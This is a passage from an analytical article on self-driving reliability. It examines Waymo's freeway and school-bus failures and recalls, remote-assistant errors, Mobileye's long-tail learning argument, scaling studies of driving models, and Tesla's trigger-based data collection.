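The crash figures also leave out some harms. None of the closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision, so they don't affect the crash rate, and a car that delays an ambulance wouldn't either. The record is still short for judging the worst outcomes. About 100 people die on American roads each day, or roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, average American drivers would have had only three or four deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. A rare failure that kills several people at once could outweigh a good record of that length.

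### How Koopman and Waymo read the record

In his 2026 essay, Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably never see the grand prize and might conclude that it doesn't exist. A driving system trained on ordinary miles has the same problem with severe crashes. More data helps, but Koopman thinks edge cases are practically infinite in number. The sensible goal is to catch enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk. He considers that "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

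He also worries that retraining may not fix a problem even after a company has found it. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one model turns sensor data directly into driving. This approach produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but it may be hard to find the training data that corrects a particular fault. The failure at closed freeway lanes fits this worry, since it returned about three months after every affected car had the new software. It fits his suspected cause less well, because Waymo describes its system as more than a single end-to-end model, with a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

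Koopman also argues that the industry has already conceded the point by hiring remote assistants. He doesn't object to them, but says that for them to succeed, the car must request help when it needs it, the assistant must understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to act, and the assistant must not make a mistake the car can't correct. In San Antonio, the first condition seems to have failed, because the car drove on into water it had detected. On July 4 a team was standing by, but even tow trucks could not get through the traffic.

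Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told the New York Times that edge cases were becoming less frequent as the company expanded and that the recent recalls were proactive. The number of recalls per mile is consistent with her first claim, but seven kinds of failure are limited evidence.

Waymo gave a fuller reply in August with *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It accepts Koopman's premise that nobody can find every edge case on the road, and relies on simulation to find some of them before its cars do. Waymo also uses an AI system called the Critic to review the millions of miles the fleet drives each week, along with tens of billions in simulation, and flag bad driving, including faults as minor as uncomfortable braking. This lets Waymo learn from trips on which nothing went wrong, as airlines do when they search flight data for unsteady landings. But the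 Critic, like the fuzzers that look for software bugs, can flag only what it recognises as a mistake.

One of the lessons uses a police officer's hand signals at a crash scene as an example of what the car must interpret. Less than three months later, Waymo recalled its whole fleet because cars did not stay stopped for such signals. The company had evidently identified the problem in advance but not fixed it in time to avoid a recall, although it had updated the cars before it filed the recall.

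Koopman and Waymo differ most over how well a fix for one situation applies to others. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, says the goal is to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before". The June update was a fair small-scale test of that goal, because it was meant to help the car recognise freeway construction zones in general, not only those it had already entered. The eleven closed-lane incidents in under six weeks are evidence against that kind of generalisation, but how strong the evidence is depends on how many closures the cars handled correctly in the same period. Waymo could publish that number before it asks California to let it back on the freeways.

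## Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars began having trouble with closed freeway lanes when they moved onto a new kind of road, but they also had trouble with stopped school buses, which are common on the streets they already used. Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop arm, a hinged stop sign. Waymo's engineers found a reason its cars were driving past stopped buses and corrected the software within two months of the first known event, but the violations continued.

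### From the first investigation to the second

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

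Waymo's recall report to NHTSA attributes the fault to an interaction between two parts of the software. One made the car move on when it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The other predicted what other vehicles would do, and the August release changed how it did so. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

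Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, and on the 5th it assured the Austin school district that updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, counts 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

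The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets for about eight hours each day, around the start and end of school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

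Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 cars, on 10 December. The remedy was the update that every car had already received by 17 November, so the recall added no new software. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, counts the update and the recall as two failed fixes, but the filing describes only one fix.

In early December the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that another two or three violations followed. By mid-January the district's total was 24 violations.

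The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, began its own inquiry on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). It later expanded the inquiry to include a violation on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a "recall query" into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of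 incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

### Whether the violations became rarer

Most of the cases came after the fix, but that does not mean the rate went up, because vehicles drove with the original fault for only about two months. Austin's count gives a better idea of the rate. The table's weeks of classes are estimates that leave out holidays.

| Period | Weeks of classes | Violations | Per week |
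|---|---|---|---|
| August to 20 November 2025 | 13 | 19 in Austin | 1.5 |
| 21 November to mid-January | 5 | 5 in Austin | 1 |
| Mid-January to end of March | 10 | at least 1 in Austin | unknown |
| April to early November 2026 | 20 | no citations, according to Waymo | 0, if Waymo is right |

The first drop is weak evidence of improvement. At the old rate, Waymo would have averaged seven or eight violations in five weeks, with about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer.

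Twenty weeks without a citation would be much stronger evidence, since even one violation a week would have produced about 20. If Waymo's statement is complete, something improved in 2026, possibly the software, the remote assistants' answers or how often the cars went near buses.

Some violations also go uncited, including the first event Waymo traced to the fault. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the car. Of Austin's first 24 violations, 19 occurred by 20 November, so NHTSA's confidential list must either include many later incidents that are not in that count or omit many of the early ones.

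### Comparing Waymo with Austin's drivers

Human drivers account for nearly all illegal passings in Austin. School Transportation News reports that the district had 10,000 to 12,000 a year before it installed the cameras in 2024, and now has a little over 7,000. Waymo's 24 would be about one in 300 of the current total if both figures cover the same period.

Waymo also has far fewer cars. Koopman puts its Austin fleet at 200, which gives 12 violations per 100 cars, and estimates the figure for human drivers at about one per 100. Waymo's rate per car is therefore roughly ten times as high. But NHTSA's figures imply that each Waymo drove about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as much as an ordinary American car, so its rate per mile would be only about three times as high.

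Even miles driven are a poor denominator, because a robotaxi that operates late at night encounters few school buses. The best denominator is the number of stopped school buses each car has encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but Waymo's answer is not public.

Koopman also argues that people are more trainable than a Waymo, citing a police estimate that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, about 99% of those ticketed would avoid a second one even if the first had taught them nothing. The fall in yearly violations after the cameras arrived is better evidence that people learned.

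### The remote assistant's answer

Most of the violations are known only from short videos or as numbers in a list. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the 12 January violation step by step.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

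The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings, since the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. The agent gave the wrong answer, but the car had needed the agent's help with a bus that had its red lights flashing, even in good light.

The agent only gave advice, and the car kept driving itself. Even so, Koopman thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote assistance, except within very narrow limits. His four conditions for its success apply to the exchange in Austin as follows:

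1. Knowing when to ask. The car did ask, which is not a given, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
2. Understanding the scene. This can require seeing what happened before the call, such as a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile back. The NTSB has not reported what the agent in Novi could see.
3. Time and control. A complicated scene can take tens of seconds or more to understand, but the car was already standing still and could safely have waited.
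4. Avoiding mistakes the car can't correct. The agent's answer was wrong, and the car acted on it.

In Austin, a wrong "yes" would only have delayed an empty car until the bus left, but the wrong "no" sent it past children who were boarding. Waymo could ask a second assistant to confirm every "no". If each assistant independently made one mistake in 100 answers, both would be wrong once in 10,000. The benefit would be smaller if both were looking at the same unclear picture.

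### Why the fix fell short

The best-supported explanation is that "passing a school bus" covers several faults. Waymo's correction was mainly for cars that stop and then leave because their software determines that they are in the way. Koopman says many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. Hafezizadeh says some cars did not stop at all, while others treated the bus like an ordinary stop sign. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it described, though Austin alone had counted 19 passings. Some of the difference may be passings that did not lead to a citation.

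The staged installation probably explains some of the five violations after 5 November. Some cars still lacked the correction on 14 November, and Waymo traced citations as late as that day to the old fault. The staged installation cannot explain the violations in January.

Direct evidence of human error exists for only one incident. NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote assistants played in the others, but no public document contains the answer.

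There is only indirect evidence that Waymo had too few examples of stopped school buses. Waymo collected data on different light patterns in its December session, which suggests that its engineers wanted more variety. School buses were not scarce, since a fleet could record them on any school day, but Waymo may have lacked examples of particular lights, angles or traffic.

Waymo said in January that it was still reviewing what it had collected in that session, so the later violations may have happened before the cars had learned from it. Those violations therefore do not show that extra examples fail to help.

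The August software release unintentionally triggered the original fault, and this is well documented. There is no public evidence that the November correction caused another fault. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes such faults hard to train away, but he acknowledges that this is speculation.

It is also unclear how much of the problem was new. Waymo found the fault while studying "increased rates" of its cars passing stopped buses, which suggests that they had sometimes done so before. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB to examine this but thinks its final report will take 12 to 24 months.

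Until a fault is fixed, a company can keep its cars out of the situations that trigger it. Waymo restricted its service on the day of the San Antonio flood, but it kept driving in Austin during school hours. It defended its record by saying its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. Koopman replies that a good overall record does not excuse a danger the company could avoid. He suggests narrower measures than an eight-hour shutdown, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The second would cause some unnecessary waiting, but it would leave less for the car or an assistant to get wrong.

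### When one encounter is not enough

Austin alone recorded at least five school bus violations after every Waymo car had the corrected software. This contradicts the simple model of learning from deployment, in which one encounter is enough and the cars would have learned to handle stopped school buses on 22 September 2025. The chance of meeting something new no longer measures all the remaining risk, because some of it comes from situations the company already knows about.

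The assumption could still hold if each underlying fault counts as a separate situation. There would then be more situations to learn than it seemed, and a repair would remove less risk than its label suggests.

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the installation, and the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. At its autumn 2026 pace, it would drive about 31 million miles over the same period. A larger fleet finds a fault sooner, but it also repeats the fault more often before the repair is installed, unless the company makes repairs faster as it grows.

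Repairs to how the cars handle school buses are relatively easy to check because the cars meet school buses so often. If violations were still occurring at 1.5 a week, two weeks of classes would pass without one only about 5% of the time, so such a gap would be fairly good evidence of improvement. For a failure that occurs once in 100 million miles, equally strong evidence would require 300 million miles without a repeat, more than Waymo's fleet had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

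## Driving models trained on ever more data

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fleet had met the situation many times, so one encounter is not always enough for a fleet to learn what to do. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), writing for Mobileye in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, give a mathematical reason to expect this of systems that learn to drive by imitating recorded drivers. They argue that common scenes interfere with what a network learns from rare ones, so the rarer a case is, the more examples of it the network needs.

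### How common scenes can drown out rare ones

Engineers usually train a neural network with a form of stochastic gradient descent. They show it an example, slightly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to bring its output closer to the answer in that example, and repeat. In imitation learning, the answer is what the recorded driver did.

Many scenes allow several safe actions. Behind a double-parked van, half of all drivers might pull out and half might wait. A network that already gives each action a 50% chance has nothing left to learn there, but each recorded driver does one or the other, and training still shifts the weights towards that action. These shifts cancel out on average but leave random variation in the weights, including those the network needs for the road worker's hand-held sign.

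The derivation compares this wobble with the useful signal.

1. In T training examples, a case with probability p appears about pT times. Each appearance pushes the relevant weight in the same direction, so the signal grows as pT.
2. The ambiguous common scenes push the same weight at random, so their combined effect grows only as √T. If the input has d dimensions, about 1/√d of each push falls in the direction that matters for the rare case. The noise is therefore about √(T/d).
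3. Signal divided by noise is p√(Td). This reaches one when T is about 1/(dp²), and until then the network can't learn the case reliably.
4. Suppose the tail follows a power law with exponent a, and the network has learned every case more common than the k-th. The remaining error ε is the total probability of the other cases, which is proportional to k^(1 − a). The k-th case itself has a probability proportional to k^(−a), so p is proportional to ε^(a/(a − 1)).
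5. Putting this into the formula for T makes the required data proportional to 1/ε^(2a/(a − 1)). The error therefore falls as T^(−(a − 1)/(2a)).

The memorizing model, in which one encounter is enough, gave an exponent of (a − 1)/a, which is twice as large. Halving the exponent squares the factor by which the data must grow for a given improvement.

| Tail exponent a | Learning exponent, memorizing | Learning exponent, with noise | Data for a tenfold cut, memorizing | Data for a tenfold cut, with noise |
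|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100,000 times as much | 10 billion times as much |

With d = 1,000, a model needs about 100,000 examples to learn a road worker's sign that appears in one scene in 10,000, and ten of those examples contain the sign. For a T-shirt that appears in one scene in 100 million, it needs ten trillion examples, of which 100,000 contain the T-shirt.

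The penalty applies only to cases rarer than about one in d. A case that occurs in one scene in 100 takes about 100 examples to appear once, and by then its signal already exceeds the noise. If d were a million, the penalty would not apply to the road worker's sign either, so how much the argument matters in practice depends on d, which is hard to determine for a real driving network.

### What the derivation assumes

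The calculation concerns a neural network with one hidden layer. Nine in ten examples are slight variations of one common scene, which has two correct answers, and a coin toss picks the one used for each example. The rest are rare cases, each with one fixed answer that can't be inferred from the answers to the others.

The slowdown in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example comes from the training method. Each rare case has a fixed answer, so a lookup table could store it after one appearance. The example therefore doesn't support their description of the slowdown as an information-theoretic limit, which would mean that the data don't contain enough information.

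Even for that method, the argument looks incomplete. In the network they construct as the ideal solution, the hidden units that handle rare cases switch off when the common scene appears. These units receive no update while off, so the common scene should stop disturbing them once training gets close to the solution. The noise may still slow the network before then, but the derivation estimates the sizes of signal and noise without following training to that point.

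They also conjecture that deeper networks would do worse because noise compounds from layer to layer, but they offer no measurements. They analyse plain gradient descent, while many developers use methods such as AdamW, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately.

Developers could test the central claim directly by keeping the number of hand-held signs in a training set fixed, adding more and more ordinary driving, and training once through each resulting dataset. In the memorizing model, the extra driving doesn't affect how well the car handles the signs. If common scenes drown out rare ones, the car should get worse at handling the signs, because the signal stays the same while the noise grows.

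Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion. On the same day, it published a companion post presenting Meteor, an in-house tool for finding and correcting rare failures, as a way around the problem. That interest is a reason to check the numbers, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

### Checking the estimate of 10^20

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate the severity of the problem with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of more than 400 language models. They give its exponent as less than 0.1. At 0.1, cutting the error from one in 100 to one in 10,000 takes 100^(1/0.1), or 10^20, times as much data. The companion post extends the calculation to an error of one in a million, which takes 10^40 times as much data as one in 100.

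The arithmetic is correct, but the exponent is not Chinchilla's. The formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the original paper, is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The exponent for data is 0.28. Even that may be too low. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit gives 0.37.

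The smaller number may come from an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), which reported exponents below 0.1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the two sets of exponents play the same role but have different values because they belong to different formulas.

| Data exponent | Data for a 100-fold cut | Data for a 10,000-fold cut | Years for a 100-fold cut if data double every six months |
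|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, as Mobileye assumes | 10^20 times as much | 10^40 times as much | 33 |
| 0.28, original Chinchilla fit | 14 million times | 190 trillion times | 12 |
| 0.37, corrected fit | 290,000 times | 86 billion times | 9 |

The correction reduces the estimate for a hundredfold cut by a factor of at least seven trillion. The corrected estimate is still far too high for a company that plans simply to collect more driving, so the practical advice remains sound even though the original estimate was much too high.

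Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theory fits the original paper's value of 0.28 much better than the 0.1 they used. They say that natural language has a tail exponent of about 2, for which their formula gives 0.25. This doesn't prove the theory, because the memorizing model also gives 0.28 if the tail exponent is 1.39.

The Chinchilla formula describes loss, which is not a failure rate. Loss measures how little probability the model assigned to what came next. A model that correctly assigns a 50% chance to each of the two actions behind the double-parked van has a loss of 0.69 there, no matter how much data it was trained on or how safely it could drive. The 1.69 in the formula estimates this kind of unavoidable uncertainty in text, and only the other two terms can shrink.

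For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which the data term accounts for 0.16. Using 14 million times as much data would cut this term a hundredfold but lower the total loss by only about 8%.

Average loss can also hide a serious danger. Mobileye's companion post gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road facing traffic. If a car met this once in ten million scenes and failed every time, the failures would add only one in ten million to its overall error rate. Training would therefore do very little to correct them, even though anyone could reproduce them at will.

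Such a formula can't be trusted over a 14-million-fold range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes fitting the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and using it to predict the losses of larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew, and the gap in the main test was only fiftyfold.

### Measured prediction error in driving

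Several groups have directly measured how driving models scale. They usually start with prediction error. The model receives a recorded scene and predicts a path for the next few seconds, and the researchers compare that path with the one the human driver took.

Waymo ran the largest of these studies, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, cut into 541 million overlapping examples. They trained 84 models to predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds. The loss fell as a power law in computing power, but the formula fitted much better when it included a constant floor.

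Waymo's study also shows how to divide computing power between training on more examples and training a larger model. For the lowest loss, the number of examples should grow as computing power to the 0.44, and the size of the model as computing power to the 0.63. With ten times the computing power, a developer should use about 2.8 times as many examples and a model about 4.3 times as large. Mobileye's exponent of 0.1 describes how fast the error falls, so it isn't comparable to these.

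At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and it needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because a model needs many examples to capture less common kinds of driving.

In a study by the chip maker NVIDIA, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data more directly. They trained a network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of camera footage and measured how far its prediction of the driver's position was from the actual position after three seconds. The part of the error above a floor fell by about 24% with each doubling of the data (an exponent of about 0.4). But by 8,192 hours, the floor made up about 93% of the error, and the last doubling reduced the total by only 2.6%, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres.

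From there, Naumann and colleagues estimate that another 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement about 29,000, and a 5% improvement about 273,000. These figures are probably optimistic, because when they fitted the formula to runs of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours.

However, the slowdown was partly due to the model. A version with a larger image-processing network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's performance with 8,192. Baniodeh and colleagues list the limited dataset, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of each scene as possible explanations for Waymo's floor. A floor in one of these curves is therefore not necessarily a limit on how well a machine can learn to drive.

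*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study involving the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, increased the training data from 10,000 to 4 million recorded demonstrations (about 30,000 hours). The exponent was 0.19, less than half of NVIDIA's, yet error fell 12% with each doubling of the data, several times NVIDIA's gain at the end of its range. This is because Zheng and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor, so their exponent applies to all of the error, while NVIDIA's applies only to the part above a floor, which was small by the end of its range.

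Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million video frames in *DriveVLA-W0*. They suspected that large models learn slowly because each scene comes with only one recorded action. So they also trained some models to predict the images the camera would record, which gives a model much more to learn from in each scene.

Over the final hundredfold increase in data, one design's prediction error fell by only 0.6% per doubling when it was trained with actions alone, but by 6% when image prediction was added. This fits Mobileye's view that one observed action is weak evidence, though it does not test whether common scenes keep a model from learning from rare ones.

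When Li and colleagues trained their other large design on actions alone, its error fell by 3.7% per doubling over the same range, slightly faster than with image prediction. Their claim that models trained only on actions quickly saturate therefore fits the first design much better than the second.

### Whether the models also drove better

A model can predict a human driver's path well and still drive badly. On the road, a small steering error moves the car to a place where no recorded driver would have been, and the next error starts from there. Prediction tests don't measure this accumulation, because a mistake on one example doesn't affect the next.

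Researchers test for this in closed-loop simulation, where the model's actions determine what happens next. Strictly, the term also requires other road users to react to the model, but Waymo's simulator mixes reactive vehicles with recorded ones, and the NVIDIA tests contained hardly any traffic. The table compares these results and those from *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

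| Study | Training data | Prediction | Driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | up to 447,000 hours | improves as a power law in computing power, above a floor | failures fall with computing power |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | exponent of 0.4 above a floor; 2.6% better in the last doubling | no improvement after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations | exponent of 0.19; 12% better per doubling | improves unevenly, with no power law |
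| Li and colleagues | 70,000 to 70 million frames | 0.6% to 6% better per doubling at the end | no closed-loop test; collisions with non-reacting traffic fall 2% to 8% per doubling |
| Jeon and colleagues | 100 to 80,000 scenes | levels off at about 10,000 scenes | imitation levels off at 10,000 to 20,000 scenes |

Waymo's result is the most encouraging. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a simulated drive as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as computing power increased. But a car that drives too cautiously also fails, so the failure rate is not a crash rate. The researchers caution that they tested too small a range of computing power to establish a power law.

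NVIDIA's model, by contrast, stopped improving early. On two simulated highways, the distance it drove before leaving the road grew with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre through five more doublings of the data. Rare events can't explain this plateau, since the main task was staying in a lane. Naumann and colleagues attribute it partly to the model's own small errors, which put it in positions that the human recordings didn't include. Making part of the model larger did not help.

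In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, navigation and efficiency scores kept rising with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a poor match between prediction and driving because they compared models with different designs. This doesn't explain the NVIDIA and Li Auto results, which came from increasing the data for a single design. Waymo's model differed in other ways that may matter more. It received the positions of road users instead of camera images, and at each step it generated 128 possible paths and chose one that agreed well with the rest, which would tend to discard odd mistakes.

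Jeon and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises in simulation and receives rewards for good results. They used nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. With imitation, the rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 18% after training on 100 scenes to 7.3% after 5,000, and it was still 7.3% after 80,000. With reinforcement learning, the rate fell from 9.1% after 100 scenes to 2.3% after 10,000, a drop of about 19% each time the number of scenes doubled.

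Reinforcement learning may avoid part of Mobileye's problem because the model does not have to copy one driver's choice among several good ones. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of data, because the researchers also gave the reinforcement learner ten times as much practice at 10,000 scenes as at 100. They kept the imitation model at only 1.4 million weights, so its plateau after the equivalent of 50 hours of scenes is weak evidence of what a large model could learn from 447,000 hours.

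### How the models learned rare situations

None of these studies measured how the failure rate in a rare, dangerous situation changes as the total amount of ordinary driving grows, which is the evidence the long-tail argument most needs. Baniodeh and colleagues divided their curves by type of road user, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Li and colleagues tested their models on 100 challenging scenarios but reported only averages, and they had already added many safety-critical events to the training data.

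Naumann and colleagues measured error separately for each manoeuvre. Lane keeping made up 92% of their data, turns 5% and lane changes 3%. According to their fitted curves, increasing the training data from 16 to 8,192 hours reduced the error by about 42% for lane keeping, 41% for turns and 32% for lane changes. Lane changes, the rarest manoeuvre, improved least, but turns improved almost as much as lane keeping despite being much rarer. The last doubling of the data reduced the error by 3.5% for turns and about 2.5% for the other two. Frequency alone apparently doesn't determine how fast a model learns, although a manoeuvre that makes up 3% of driving is too common to count as an edge case.

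Jeon and colleagues looked at reversing, a rarer maneuver that made up less than 1% of their data. The imitation model had no collisions while reversing after training on more than 5,000 scenes, but the test contained so few reversing cases that the results varied widely.

They also measured how much more accurately other vehicles' positions one second later could be predicted from the model's internal state than from the raw input. For straight driving, the gain in accuracy rose from 4 percentage points at 100 scenes to 13 at 10,000, then fell to 12 at 80,000. For reversing, it rose from 2 points to 4 to 5 over the same range. The rare manoeuvre improved more slowly but was still improving after the common one had levelled off, as one would expect with a long tail. The differences are small, so the pattern is only suggestive.

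More data did not enable the imitation model to detect danger in time. In scenes that ended in a collision, its internal signal about the nearby vehicle became clearly concentrated around the car only in the last second. With more training scenes, the model got better at ignoring distant vehicles but not at identifying which nearby ones were getting closer.

Zheng and colleagues divided their data into 23 types of scenario and found that adding examples of two rare types sharply reduced the error on them. They also removed two other types from training, one of which involved steering around an obstacle on a highway. After training on 50,000 demonstrations of other scenarios, the model did worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million demonstrations, the gap narrowed, and the model handled the highway obstacles better than some of the scenarios it had trained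 on.

In that experiment, training on ordinary driving helped the model handle the missing cases. Mobileye's derivation rules this out because it assumes that the answers to rare cases are unrelated. But steering around an obstacle at high speed has a lot in common with driving fast and with steering around obstacles slowly. It is still unclear how much a case like a T-shirt with a stop sign on it has in common with other cases.

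Even Waymo's dataset is too small to show how a model learns the rarest cases. Its 447,000 hours cover 5.6 million miles, about as far as the company's driverless fleet travelled in ten days in autumn 2026. If the T-shirt appears once in 100 million miles, there is about a 5% chance that the dataset contains it. To plot a learning curve for such a case, a developer would first have to find or stage enough examples.

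## Searching for rare cases on purpose at Tesla and Mobileye

With targeted collection, a company searches through far more driving than it could label and keeps only the moments it is looking for. Tesla does much of this searching inside customers' cars as they drive, while Mobileye searches recordings it has already collected.

### Triggers in Tesla's cars

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described the company's system in 2021. The newsletter Dynamically Typed and the chip maker NVIDIA describe the same main steps.

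1. Tesla installed a new neural network in customers' cars in "shadow mode", in which the network made predictions without controlling the car.
2. Programs called triggers watched for signs of a mistake or an unusual scene, and the car uploaded the moments they picked out.
3. People labelled the objects in each clip, with help from radar readings and from neural networks too slow to run in a car.
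4. Engineers turned the mistakes into tests for later versions, added similar clips to the training data and retrained the network.
5. The new network went back into the cars in shadow mode, and the engineers adjusted the triggers.

A trigger can be a simple rule. *Are All Data Necessary?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one that fires when the software's planned path differs from what the driver does. A trigger can also be a small classifier that scores each moment from signals inside the driving network. The car flags the data for upload when the score passes a threshold, according to codecompass00's *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*. Tesla had 221 triggers in 2021, and Dynamically Typed suggested another for unlit traffic lights on the back of a moving truck.

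Tesla ran this loop seven times before the first release of that version of its driver-assistance software. The resulting dataset contained a million ten-second videos from each of eight cameras, with six billion labelled objects, and totalled 1.5 petabytes (AIwire, 2021). One of Karpathy's examples was a truck that threw up enough dust and debris to block the cameras' view completely for several seconds.

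A million ten-second clips amount to about 2,800 hours of driving, less than a hundredth of the 447,000 hours in Waymo's later study. Tesla used its clips to train a network to recognise objects and judge their distance and speed, while Waymo used its data to train models to predict movement. Still, Tesla evidently thought a small, carefully chosen dataset was worth seven rounds of searching.

Having customers at the wheel makes the search much easier, because their driving shows what a person would have done. Once a robotaxi company removes its safety drivers, it has no human driving to compare with its software's, so it needs other signs of trouble, such as the faults that Waymo's Critic flags.

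### Musk's 10 billion miles

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes the remark and reports that Teslas had driven nearly 6 billion miles by the end of September 2025 using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires a person to watch the road. Musk had earlier suggested that 6 billion would be enough, according to Electrek.

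The fleet has since passed the new target. Carscoops reports a total of 10.03 billion miles, growing by about 29 million a day.

A fixed mileage target fits poorly with the reason Musk gave for it, because if the tail follows a power law, there is no particular mileage at which the job is finished. In the memorizing model, going from 6 billion to 10 billion miles cuts the chance of meeting something new by 23% if the tail exponent is 2, and by 10% if it is 1.25. Most of the miles in the total are also never selected by a trigger, so the total is a better measure of how much driving Tesla has been able to search than of how much data it has trained on.

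Karpathy, who had left Tesla by then, said in an October 2025 interview that each added "nine" of reliability takes the same amount of work. Going from 90% to 99% adds one nine, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds another. The first step prevents 90 failures in every 1,000 attempts and the second prevents nine, so each nine takes as much work as the one before but prevents only a tenth as many failures.

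Even so, Karpathy's rule is more optimistic than the memorizing model, in which a tail exponent of 2 means that each nine requires about 100 times as much driving as all the driving before it. Both can hold only if engineers keep finding ways to get more from an hour of work, for example with better triggers or a larger fleet. The remark is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, and the next nine may not follow it.

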